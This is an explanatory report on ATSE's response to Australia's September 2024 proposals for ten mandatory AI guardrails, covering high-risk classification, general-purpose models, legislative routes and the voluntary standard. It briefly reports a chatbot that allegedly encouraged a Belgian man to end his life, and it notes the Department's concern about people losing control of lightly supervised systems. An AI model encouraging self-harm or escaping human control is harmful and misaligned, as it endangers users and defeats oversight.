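# ATSE's submission on Australia's 2024 proposals for mandatory AI guardrails

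## ATSE and the Australian proposals of September 2024

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed ten legal duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the plan in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), and invited public comment. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), a learned academy whose elected Fellows advise government on technology, was one of the bodies that responded publicly. The government abandoned the plan in December 2025, and in November 2026 it announced mandatory safeguards for the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

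In June 2023 ATSE reported a membership of more than 900 technologists, engineers and applied scientists. It exerts influence through reports for government bodies, submissions to consultations and public statements, and has no regulatory role. ATSE's *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI Practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023) described the academy's advice as impartial, practical and evidence-based.

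ATSE had helped to supply evidence for the government's AI policy well before it commented on the proposed guardrails. It wrote a report on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) for the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government on science. The government's first discussion paper on AI regulation, in June 2023, drew on an expert report that ATSE had co-led, apparently this one.

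### From discussion paper to proposals

The Australian Government took comments on the discussion paper from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It asked whether Australia had the right governance arrangements for AI, and heard from members of the public, digital rights groups, universities, industry bodies, law firms, health organisations and its own agencies. ATSE's submission, dated 26 July 2023, supported regulation in proportion to risk.

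In its interim response of January 2024, the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm. It also committed to a risk-based approach, under which low-risk uses such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather would continue largely as before. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, gave the political reason in iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, saying that Australians saw the value of AI but wanted someone to identify and tackle the risks. ATSE welcomed the interim response too.

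The government set up a temporary AI Expert Group to work out the options. InnovationAus' *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) said the group had 12 members and led a seven-month process. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said only that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. Members brought expertise in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) noted that Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney, was a member. Professor Bronwyn Fox, a Fellow of ATSE, was another. Fox's membership gave the academy a personal link to the drafting, although ATSE has described Fox as its Fellow and not as its delegate.

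Consultation on the proposals paper opened on 5 September 2024 and closed on 4 October. Respondents had four weeks, compared with about nine in the 2023 round, to address a 67-page paper with 16 questions on the definition of high-risk AI, the guardrails and three possible legal routes. The response was still large, with 275 submissions published by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

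### The ten guardrails

The Department proposed to divide the duties between two kinds of organisation. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both, and people who only use the finished product would have had no new duties. In summary, the draft divided the duties as follows.

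| Guardrail | Developers would | Deployers would |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for what, how they will comply and how they train staff | Publish the same kind of process, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify risks and take steps to reduce them | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of their own use and watch for new ones |
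| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, keep records and store the data securely | Do the same for any data they add |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model against measures that suit its purpose, then keep refining the system after release | Monitor the system in use for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and step in | Give the people in charge the skills to interpret its output and know its limits |
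| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content where this is technically feasible | Tell people when AI helps decide something about them or when they are dealing with an AI system, and do their best to label content |
| 7. Challenge | (no duty in the draft) | Run a complaints process for people whom the system affects badly |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Explain the system's capabilities, risks and limits to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to developers |
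| 9. Records | Keep technical records of data, design, training and testing | Keep records of how they deploy and use the system |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the system complies before anyone deploys it | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or another significant change |

One of the Department's examples of high-risk AI is an automated CV scanner that judges whether a person is suitable for a job. Under the proposals, the software company would check its training data for bias, test whether the scanner treats men and women alike, record the results and complete a conformity assessment before selling the product. The employer would tell applicants that AI had played a part in the decision, put a competent person in charge of the system and hear complaints. If a pattern of unfair rejections emerged, the employer would have to report it to the software company, which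 could then correct the model.

The Department proposed assigning each duty to whoever has the information and the power to act on it. An employer that rents access to a model over the internet cannot inspect the training data, so the developer has to. Duties are harder to divide for open-source models, which a deployer can download and alter. A deployer that keeps altering a model eventually becomes a developer, and the Department asked for views on when that happens. It noted that in the European Union, a company takes on the developer's duties once it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it.

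Several of the guardrails were less strict, or less settled, than their titles suggest. On human oversight, the Department accepted that a person cannot always watch a system in real time and that trying to may make the system less reliable. In such cases, it would be enough if someone could review a decision afterwards and reverse it. The Department asked only for best efforts on labelling, because watermarks (hidden marks that software can detect in AI-generated content) still had technical drawbacks. The record-keeping guardrail was stricter and would require any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government.

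The largest open question was whether developers themselves, third parties or a government body would assess compliance under the tenth guardrail. The Department did not choose, partly because it was unsure that Australia had enough qualified assessors. Self-assessment would be much less demanding for developers than an outside audit, so nobody reading the paper in September 2024 could tell how strict the whole scheme would be.

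### Why the duties would apply before harm

Australian law already covers much of what AI systems do, through statutes on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, corporations and online safety, and through sector rules such as those for medical devices. The Department did not propose to replace any of these laws, but it objected that they mostly take effect after someone has suffered harm, and that many of them bind the business using an AI model but not the company that built it.

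Both features make existing rights hard to use. Suppose the CV scanner rejects an applicant because of her sex. She may well have a claim under discrimination law, but she first has to find out that software made the decision. She then has to show why it did, and the company that owns the model may be unable to explain it. Legislators also wrote many of the older laws assuming that people make the decisions. Duties to test, disclose and keep records would prevent some of these cases and leave evidence in the rest.

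The second part of the Department's case was about scale. Harm from a widely used model can spread quickly across the economy and affect whole groups as well as individuals, and the same system can be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. Dealing with such harm through litigation is slow and expensive. The Department also cited the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which experts prepared after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report warned that the market moves so fast that a rule written after the event may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Australia also had a precedent in medicines and medical devices, whose manufacturers already have to meet safety requirements before they can sell their products.

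The Department's evidence for everyday harms was fairly strong. It cited a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which facial recognition software falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. It also cited an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then got too little treatment. Testing on different groups of people before release would find faults like these. The Department had much less evidence for catastrophic harm. It mentioned weaponisation and the possibility that people lose control of systems that act with little supervision, but it conceded that the likelihood and severity of such a loss of control remained unclear because few researchers had studied the question. It relied instead on the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before the science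 is settled when the possible damage is very large. A reader could accept the case for testing CV scanners and medical devices and still doubt that the same ten duties were the right response to the more extreme risks.

The Department also made an economic argument. It said low public trust in AI was slowing adoption by business, so clear rules would help the technology to spread. ATSE took much the same view.

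### ATSE's release of 5 September 2024

ATSE's *Proposed AI guardrails a welcome step in curbing potential for harm* (2024) is a short media release published on the day the consultation opened. ATSE called the proposals an important first step and supported all three of their main parts: the guardrails, the principles for deciding whether a system is high-risk, and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, non-binding guidance that the government published at the same time. ATSE considered the standard a prudent step "while the guardrails are legislated". This assumed that legislation would follow, although the government had so far promised only to consider options.

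ATSE's one reservation was about how Australia would decide which systems are high-risk. That mechanism was still under consultation, and ATSE said it would need to be "clear and accountable" so that dangerous systems were not missed. The concern was sensible because all ten guardrails depend on the classification, and a company that wrongly concludes that its product is low-risk would escape all of them. But ATSE did not say in the release who should make the decision, or to whom the decision-maker should be accountable.

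The rest of the release was about growth. Kylie Walker, ATSE's chief executive, said that greater adoption of AI could add $200 billion a year to the Australian economy if the country quickly put robust safeguards in place. The release included no source for the figure and no date by which Australia might reach it. The proposals paper cited a smaller estimate, $45 billion to $115 billion, from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. That estimate covered only generative AI, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

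Walker also argued that more investment in Australian AI would create industries and jobs and make the country less reliant on systems that others build and maintain. Walker added that a local industry would make the government better able to regulate AI development in line with Australian values. This second argument has some merit, because the Department itself observed that most highly capable general-purpose models came from abroad, and a regulator can more easily inspect a developer in Melbourne than one in California. But Australians would presumably go on using the foreign models, which a local industry would not bring under Australian control. The Department's answer to this problem was to keep its rules close to those of other countries, so that overseas developers would have less reason to object to them. Walker did not say how much investment ATSE had in mind or who should pay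 for it.

ATSE issued the release on the first day of the four-week consultation. In it, ATSE did not state a preference among the three legal routes or discuss general-purpose models or any single guardrail. Such detail would more naturally appear in a formal submission.

### The submission

Searches of ATSE's website, the policy archive APO and the consultation hub of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources found no ATSE submission to this consultation. The department's response page for *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* displayed no responses. Whether ATSE made a submission is therefore unconfirmed, and the date, length and recommendations of any submission are unknown.

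Two other ATSE documents have to substitute for its submission on the 2024 proposals. The release of 5 September 2024 is the better guide because ATSE wrote it about these proposals. The 2023 submission has more substance, with six recommendations, but ATSE wrote it in response to an earlier paper with a different scheme of risk tiers. It can show what ATSE cared about a year earlier, but not what it thought of a guardrail or legal option that the government had not yet proposed.

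The Australian Academy of Science is a separate organisation that is easy to confuse with ATSE. Its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), lodged on 4 October 2024, recommended a new AI Act to cover the whole economy. That recommendation is not evidence of ATSE's view.

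## What counts as high-risk AI, and how general-purpose models are treated

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed applying the ten guardrails only to high-risk AI, which it divided into two categories. The first covered AI that is high-risk because of a particular intended or foreseeable use, such as screening job applicants. The second covered general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which have too many possible uses for anyone to foresee them all. The Department wanted a separate category for these models because it might be too late to prevent a particular harm by the time anyone could foresee it.

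### The principles for foreseeable uses

To decide whether a use is high-risk, an organisation would have to consider the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance
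- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law
- (f) and, for all of these, how severe and how extensive the harm would be.

Australia has no national charter of rights, and its federal human rights legislation deals mostly with discrimination by age, disability, race or sex. The Department therefore included treaty obligations in principle (a). It aimed principle (c) mainly at automated decisions, especially those that people cannot opt out of and that affect their access to housing, finance or government services. Principle (e) is the broadest, and the Department's examples ranged from election disinformation to badly designed software for environmental approvals.

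Principle (f) is the one that would exclude minor uses. An organisation would consider who might be harmed, how many people, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and whether existing measures would reduce it. But the Department set no threshold. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology businesses, objected in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) that it was unclear whether a use had to meet one principle or all of them. It argued that if one was enough, (a) and (e) could catch low-risk uses.

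The Department had partly answered this by saying that organisations should consider the principles as a whole. But two companies selling the same product could still reach opposite conclusions in good faith. The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* asked for standard tools to rate the harm by criteria such as whether it is reversible and whether it is local or systemic. The university also wanted principle (f) to include likelihood. The Department's explanation of the principle already includes it, but the principle's wording does not, so this would be easy to fix.

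AIIA wanted a much higher bar, under which AI would be high-risk only if it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. This test would be easier to apply, but it could miss a CV scanner that marks women down, because that harm builds up over many rejections. AIIA also proposed a list of four high-risk uses, which did not include hiring. They were exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring that denies people services, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students.

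A more promising answer came from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, whose co-director Edward Santow sat on the government's AI Expert Group. Its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) proposed a matrix that organisations would use to weigh risks against each other and against public benefits, with human rights defined as in an existing federal statute. The submission set no numerical threshold either, but it would let a company ask a regulator or another independent body to confirm or change its assessment, and the law could make that review compulsory in some fields, such as weapons. Independent review would also be one way to provide the accountable mechanism ATSE had asked for, although ATSE did not propose it in its release.

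The Department proposed to treat defence and national security uses of AI separately from civilian uses, as the United States and the European Union do. The Human Technology Institute opposed any blanket exemption and wanted agencies to apply to an independent adjudicator case by case, much as police apply for warrants.

### Principles or a fixed list

The European Union lists high-risk uses in its AI Act, and Canada had proposed to do the same. The Department grouped the uses on the two lists into nine areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public services, essential private services, product safety, law enforcement, and justice and democratic processes. It preferred principles but asked whether Australia needed a list as well, in legislation or official guidance.

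A list of high-risk uses lets a company see quickly whether the law covers it, but the setting in which AI is used is often a poor guide to the risk. The Human Technology Institute gave the example of a hospital that uses AI to manage its stationery. This harmless tool would be high-risk if the list included every use of AI in healthcare. A supermarket that secretly matched customers' faces to their social media profiles might not be covered, because supermarkets are not an obviously high-risk setting. The EU exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment, which solves the hospital's problem, but exemptions cannot add a use that the list has missed.

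Lists also go out of date. The Productivity Commission warned in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that an incomplete or outdated list gives businesses false certainty. The University of Sydney expected some uses on the foreign lists, such as evaluating learning outcomes, to become routine. But the think tank Per Capita called for a list of specific high-risk activities in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

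Most of these bodies wanted some combination of the two approaches. AIIA favoured principles plus a short list with scheduled reviews, while the Productivity Commission and the University of Sydney saw a use for examples that are kept up to date. The Human Technology Institute would treat a setting such as employment as one sign of high risk, which other factors could outweigh. The Institute's approach seems best, because companies get an early warning from the list and the hospital can still show that its stationery software is harmless.

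ATSE, which supported the principles, did not discuss a list in its release.

### ATSE's six recommendations of July 2023

In the government's 2023 discussion paper, low-risk AI had limited, reversible or brief effects, and medium-risk AI had serious effects that were ongoing and difficult to reverse, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of artificial intelligence in Australia*. The high-risk level was for effects that were systemic, irreversible or perpetual, as Mondaq's *Calculated risk* summarised it. ATSE called this fundamentally the right approach and recommended that the government:

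1. keep its rules consistent with the OECD's AI principles and able to adapt to new technology
2. cover systems under development, with requirements in proportion to their potential impact
3. check each system's risk category against its real-world outcomes, as judged by experts in ethical AI and representatives of the people affected
4. require reports of aggregate data on medium-risk systems, to reveal whether they worsen systemic disadvantage
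5. count the risk from the data that go into a system, as well as from its outputs and impact
6. apply Australian privacy and data security rules wherever a system's servers are.

This is the order in the submission's summary. ATSE reversed the last two recommendations in the body, so "recommendation 5" could mean either.

ATSE argued for the second recommendation on the grounds that four of the six main steps in developing an AI system come before its public release. It wanted oversight of training data and testing during those steps, and no testing where someone could reasonably expect large or irreversible harm to people or critical systems. It also warned against rules onerous enough to stifle research.

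The third recommendation addressed the concern that well-intentioned AI systems can cause harm. ATSE gave the example of software designed to show people the most relevant advertisements, which might repeatedly show gambling advertisements to someone prone to addiction. A regulator that considered only the developer's purpose would miss this. The fourth recommendation addressed problems that are hard to detect from individual decisions. A company can give each rejected person a plausible explanation while the pattern across thousands of decisions stays hidden. ATSE added that the explanation may come from the AI system itself, with no way to verify it. Totals across all decisions would reveal the pattern and give people evidence to challenge a decision.

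ATSE argued that private information used in training can resurface in a model's outputs, and that medical results or student assessments are sensitive as soon as someone enters them. It wanted the sensitivity of such data to help determine the risk category.

By September 2024 the Department had replaced the three levels with a single distinction between high-risk AI and all other AI. Its plan covered development through the duties on data and testing. Data sensitivity was not a separate principle and would count only indirectly, for example through the right to privacy under (a). The plan differed most from ATSE's recommendation on real-world outcomes. Organisations would classify their own systems by intended and foreseeable uses, with no role for the outside experts and affected people whom ATSE wanted consulted. Nobody can observe outcomes until a system is in use, so ATSE's recommendation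 would in practice have required classifying systems a second time. ATSE did not raise any of this in its 2024 release.

### A recruitment tool

ATSE tested the 2023 scheme on AI recruitment software. The scheme would have classed the software as medium-risk, so the company using it would have assessed itself and explained decisions to the people involved. ATSE pointed out that a company that hires the wrong person may suffer some inconvenience and a small expense, while an applicant whom biased software repeatedly rejects loses income and opportunities, and perhaps also mental health. ATSE concluded that the software was high-risk for that applicant, despite its medium-risk classification.

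Recruitment software might rank applications and reject the bottom half before anyone reads them. Under the 2024 principles, bias by race or sex would count under (a), and damage to mental health under (b). The Department gave online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect under (c). If the training data reflect past disadvantage, whole groups will suffer, which falls under (d). Principle (e) adds little unless many employers buy the same product. Under (f), losing a job is serious and difficult to reverse, and the error may recur with every application. The tool would therefore count as high-risk, which is consistent with the Department's view of CV scanners and with ATSE's complaint.

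The Department thought that an automated rostering system could be high-risk, for instance if it did not account for an employee's caring duties, but that software that only fills in payroll details from attendance records probably was not.

The University of Sydney asked whether organisations should judge a system's risk before or after they add safeguards. The Department included the effectiveness of safeguards under principle (f), which implies they should judge it afterwards. This could defeat the purpose of the law, because a developer that tested its recruitment tool and removed the bias could declare the tool low-risk and would then have no legal duty to keep testing it. It would be safer to classify a system without counting any safeguard that the guardrails require.

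The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research and advisory body, had a more basic objection. It argued that AI should be compared with what would happen without it. A driverless car should be compared with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town with having no such tool. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 12 of every 100 suitable applicants and recruitment software wrongly rejects 8. A rule that kept the software off the market because it makes mistakes would lead to four more wrongful rejections for every 100 suitable applicants. The Commission would regulate only where the expected reduction in harm was worth more than the expected cost of the rule.

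This test is sound, but an employer will not know the software's error rate unless someone measures it. The average can also mislead, since the eight people wrongly rejected might all be women. Classifying the tool as high-risk would not ban it, and testing and record keeping would provide the evidence for the comparison. The Productivity Commission's objection is stronger against costly duties, such as an outside conformity assessment, which could delay a useful product. The Human Technology Institute's proposal to weigh public benefits would partly address that objection.

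### General-purpose models

The Department defined a GPAI model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", directly or inside other systems. It drew the wording from Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Under this definition, whether a model qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of what its developer intended.

The Department was inconsistent about how many GPAI models it meant to cover. It first described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed applying the guardrails to all GPAI models. It also asked whether a technical threshold would be better, such as 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations used in training. Canada's bill covered all GPAI models. The EU applied a minimum set of rules to all of them and further rules only to those posing a "systemic risk", while the United States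 at that time required only reporting and information sharing above certain thresholds. Applying all ten guardrails to every GPAI model would therefore have put Australia closer to Canada's unfinished bill than to EU law, although the Department said alignment with other countries was important.

ATSE did not mention general-purpose AI in its 2024 release, and it did not say in its 2023 submission whether every general-purpose model should count as high-risk.

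The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* found a flaw in the wording of the definition of general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Department had contrasted GPAI with narrow AI, which cannot serve a broader range of problems unless someone redesigns it. The bank asked how redesigning a model differs from adapting one. It gave the example of reworking a simple statistical model that classifies flowers so that it classifies trees. If that counts as adaptation, a basic and harmless model meets the definition of GPAI.

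The Department presumably did not intend this, since it wrote elsewhere about models with general cognitive abilities. A better definition could require one version of a model to perform many different tasks without retraining. The flower classifier would not meet this definition, because after the change it still does only one thing. A computation threshold would exclude it too, but AIIA criticised the EU's threshold for confusing computing power with risk and expected it to become obsolete. The University of Sydney considered computation figures useful but insufficient.

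The Reserve Bank of Australia raised a second problem, which applies to both categories. It may use AI to produce one of the many indicators that its staff weigh in a policy decision, and it could not tell whether this would make the AI high-risk. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks offers a partial answer, but Australia would have to word a similar exemption carefully, because an employer could also call a ranking of job applicants preparatory even if it read only the top ten applications.

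Organisations disagreed on whether to cover all GPAI models. The consumer group CHOICE wanted all GPAI systems designated high-risk, and Swinburne University of Technology (2024) supported including GPAI because of its broad capabilities and potential for harm. AIIA and the University of Sydney were opposed, and the Human Technology Institute had not reached a view. The Productivity Commission preferred to wait and see how the technology developed. It argued that rules against hypothetical harms would be either ineffective, because nobody knows what the harms will be, or too restrictive.

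Some of the harms had already occurred. The Department cited deepfake pornography, with almost 150,000 new videos uploaded to the 40 most used sites in the first three quarters of 2023, and a fake audio recording of a party leader that appeared two days before an election in Slovakia. Waiting would also leave deployers to test models whose training data they cannot see. But the Productivity Commission's concern about cost is a reason not to impose all ten duties on every model, however small. The Department left room for a compromise by asking whether some GPAI models should have fewer or different guardrails.

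### A customer-service chatbot

AIIA's main example of low-risk GPAI was the customer service chatbot. A retailer might, for example, use a large language model to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. According to King & Wood Mallesons, the 2023 scheme classed chatbots that direct consumers to service options as low-risk. The retailer's chatbot would also be low-risk under the 2024 principles, because a wrong reply about a parcel does the customer little harm and a phone call can correct it. If a bank used the same model to decide which borrowers qualify for hardship relief, principle (c) would apply and the use would probably be high-risk.

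Under the GPAI category, the model behind the retailer's chatbot would automatically be high-risk, so its developer would have to comply with the guardrails. It is less clear whether the retailer would. The Department distinguished a model, such as GPT-4, from a system built around it, such as the ChatGPT app, and proposed to cover all GPAI models. But it also wrote that the guardrails were for "high-risk GPAI systems", and the retailer's chatbot is a system. The University of Sydney asked which of the two the Department meant. The university considered its own chatbot, which answers questions about university policies, low-risk for policy staff who understand its limitations, but thought it could be high-risk if students received it without adjustment.

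If the GPAI category covered systems as well as models, the retailer would have to publish an accountability process, train someone to oversee the chatbot and keep compliance records, even though the chatbot only tracks parcels. AIIA's objection would then be right, but it is much weaker if the category covers only models, because the developer would do the testing and the retailer would have duties only if its own use was high-risk. Even so, a retailer that adapts the model might count as a developer, and AIIA feared that a deployer whose outputs feed back into training might too.

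The University of Sydney proposed judging GPAI by the same principles as other AI. This works well for deployers, who know how they use a model, but less well for a developer whose model has thousands of possible uses, most of which the developer will never see. Harm may also come from a product that looks harmless. The Department cited a Belgian man who reportedly ended his life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself to stop climate change. A sensible division would make every developer of a highly capable model responsible for testing it and disclosing its limits, and deployers such as retailers, universities and banks responsible for how they use it.

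## Three ways to make the guardrails law, and the voluntary standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed three legal routes for imposing the guardrails, without saying which it preferred. The government could write the guardrails into existing laws one at a time, pass framework legislation for existing laws to refer to, or pass a standalone AI Act. The routes differ mainly in who would enforce the duties and whether they would cover the companies that develop AI as well as the businesses that use it.

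The EU's AI Act lists AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud, and the Australian principles would probably classify it the same way. A small software company might train a credit-scoring model and sell it to a lender, which uses it to help decide who gets a loan, and to a phone company, which uses it to decide which customers must prepay. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates the lender, a different body regulates the phone company, and the software company may have no sector regulator.

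### Amending existing laws one at a time

Each government agency would review the laws it administers and add any missing guardrails. Existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with their current powers. The Department thought this would cause little disruption, because businesses and regulators know these laws and a company in a single sector would be less likely to face duplicate rules. The government could also make the changes gradually and learn from the early ones.

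Some regulators had already begun applying existing law to AI. In September 2023 the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, issued guidance that developers of medical software need to demonstrate the sources and quality of the text they use to train and test a model. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered an enforceable code requiring search engines to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled results. In June 2024 the Commissioner registered a standard that imposes duties on platforms that distribute open-source AI models. So existing law can reach quite far up the supply chain, but only where Parliament has already given a regulator power over the product or service.

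The Department noted that financial firms also have obligations that support responsible use of AI. An amended credit law could require the lender to tell applicants that software had scored them, keep records and let them challenge a refusal, and ASIC would enforce these duties. The Department wrote that this route could impose duties before sale only in sectors where the law already allows them, as it does for medicines. ASIC might therefore penalise the lender for using a biased model but have no power over the software company that built it. The phone company would have no new duties until Parliament or a regulator changed the telecommunications rules too, perhaps with a different definition of high-risk AI.

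Parliament could widen the credit law to cover software suppliers. But it would have to do the same in telecommunications, insurance and every other sector where companies use such software, and several regulators might check the same model. General-purpose models would be harder to cover this way, because their developers do not belong to any one sector.

The Department expected this route to produce different requirements in different sectors. It also thought some regulators might delay the work because they had other priorities or lacked money or technical skill. Strong central coordination would help, but the government might still need parts of the other two routes to impose duties before sale. Britain had also started with existing regulators. The Sunak government had given them five principles to apply, but by February 2024 it was considering binding requirements for developers of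 highly capable general-purpose models. In July 2024 the new Starmer government announced that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models.

### Framework legislation

Under this route, Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, in a new law whose provisions would bind a business only after another law was amended to refer to them. The regulator responsible for that other law would then enforce them using its existing penalties. Australia's Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 already works this way, with standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for use under other legislation. The Department expected agencies to adopt the guardrails unless they had compelling policy reasons not to. A regulator could also refer to the guardrails in non-binding guidance.

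The lender would be in much the same position as under an amended credit law, with ASIC enforcing similar duties. The software company would gain more, because if credit and telecommunications law both referred to the framework, its two customers would need the same information from it and it could prepare one set of documents. But the phone company would have no duties until telecommunications law referred to the framework, and the penalties for the same failure could still differ between the two sectors.

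The Department's assessment of this route was somewhat inconsistent. It said framework legislation would cover gaps between existing laws, so that companies could not exploit loopholes, but it also listed remaining gaps as a limitation. These claims can both be partly true, because common definitions would stop a company from exploiting differences in wording but would not help where no existing law covers the company. The Department accepted that this could leave developers without duties. It also expected the route to be slow, because several agencies would have to agree to change their laws at about the same time.

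### A standalone AI Act

An AI Act would contain the definitions, the guardrails and the means of enforcing them, and it would bind developers and deployers directly. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it where current regulators could not. The Department credited only this option with full coverage and consistent enforcement. It also expected the AI regulator to build expertise that other regulators could use, and thought an Act would make it easier to align Australia's rules with those of the EU and Canada.

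The software company would have to test its credit model and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The phone company would have duties as soon as the Act applied. The lender's position is more complicated because ASIC already regulates it. The Department proposed that the Act apply except where a sector's own law was at least as strict. If credit law gave applicants a good complaints process but no right to know that software had scored them, ASIC would go on supervising complaints, and the government would have to decide whether ASIC or the AI regulator should enforce disclosure. If the drafters handled this badly, the lender might have to report the same fault twice, or each regulator might assume that the other was dealing with it.

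The Department acknowledged the risk of duplication and proposed a mapping exercise to find overlaps. Setting up a regulator would also take time and money. The main model was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which left out AI in medical devices because another law already covered them. But the Canadian Parliament was still considering the bill, so nobody knew how well its exclusions would work.

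### What other organisations preferred

Two scientific bodies and a consumer group wanted an AI Act. The Australian Academy of Science called for one urgently and argued that Australian developers needed consistent rules across the economy. It also supported an independent regulator, which could help identify where sectors needed different treatment. Science and Technology Australia's *Mandatory guardrails for high risk AI* (2024) recommended combining an Act with a list of high-risk uses, to give researchers and industry certainty while leaving room to respond to new kinds of AI. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) wanted baseline rules for government and business, with extra rules for particular sectors as needed. ACCAN's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) also said the regulator would need enough resources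 to enforce the law.

Consistency matters more to the software company, which sells to several sectors, than to the lender, which works in one. ACCAN's baseline would matter most to the phone company's customers. If the software wrongly marks someone down, they have much the same problem whether they are refused a loan or a phone plan, and a baseline would give them some protection in either case.

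ASIC saw more merit in using existing laws, with or without framework legislation. In its submission, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it argued that these routes would assign responsibility clearly, with minimal overlap between regulators. It accepted that an AI Act might suit the duties that apply along the supply chain, but warned that an Act would bring complexities. ASIC had an interest in the outcome, since the routes it favoured would leave it in charge of AI in financial services. Its concern about overlap was still reasonable, because a lender with two regulators may receive conflicting instructions.

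The Actuaries Institute, whose members work in insurance, banking and other fields, warned in its *Consultation on mandatory guardrails for safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the proposed risk framework would pose more challenges under an AI Act than under the other routes. An Act would need one definition of high risk to suit every sector, whereas a sector regulator can adapt a definition to the products it knows.

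Academics were divided. In *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues supported framework legislation in the near term, with amendments to existing laws. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), Angus, Bailo and colleagues wanted an AI Act but thought it might exclude some heavily regulated sectors. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, asked for a flexible and scalable framework in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024). Either framework legislation or a well-drafted AI Act could fit that description.

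ASIC's objection concerns businesses that already have a regulator, while the case for an AI Act is strongest for developers without one. An Act that bound all developers, but only those deployers whose sector laws fall short of the guardrails, would address most of the concerns on both sides. The Department's version of an AI Act came close to this.

### ATSE's position on the three routes

ATSE did not choose between the three routes in its release of 5 September 2024, and any of them could include the "clear and accountable" classification mechanism it asked for. Under an amended credit law, for example, ASIC could be responsible for confirming that lending software is high-risk, while under an AI Act the new regulator could do so. Kylie Walker of ATSE also wanted robust measures "rapidly implemented". The Department thought that amending laws one by one might be slower than economy-wide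 reform, but ATSE did not argue for an AI Act on those grounds.

ATSE's earlier advice does not show which of the three routes it prefers. In May 2024, before the Department had published the routes, ATSE made a submission to an inquiry on adopting AI. ATSE's *Strategic advice* page summarises the submission as a call for a coordinated response to adopting and regulating the technology, but the Department later wrote that even amending existing laws one by one would require strong coordination.

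The same page lists no AI publication between that submission and August 2025. A formal submission on the guardrails may still exist. On its *Published responses* page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported more than 300 submissions, not all of them public, and warned that some might be missing because of technical problems during the consultation.

### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

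Businesses could start on most of the guardrails without waiting for Parliament. In a statement carried by the science news service Scimex, the government described the Voluntary AI Safety Standard as practical guidance that would give businesses certainty ahead of mandatory rules, and said it would update the standard over time. The Department expected early adopters to develop practices that a future law would require. The Tech Council of Australia told its members that the standard was for all Australian organisations, and highlighted two related documents: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

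The standard therefore covers much more AI than the proposed law would have. A retailer whose chatbot tracks parcels could follow the standard even if the chatbot was low-risk and the retailer had no legal duties. The Law Council of Australia observed that the mandatory guardrails closely mirrored the voluntary ones, and the first nine cover the same subjects in both sets, from accountability to record keeping.

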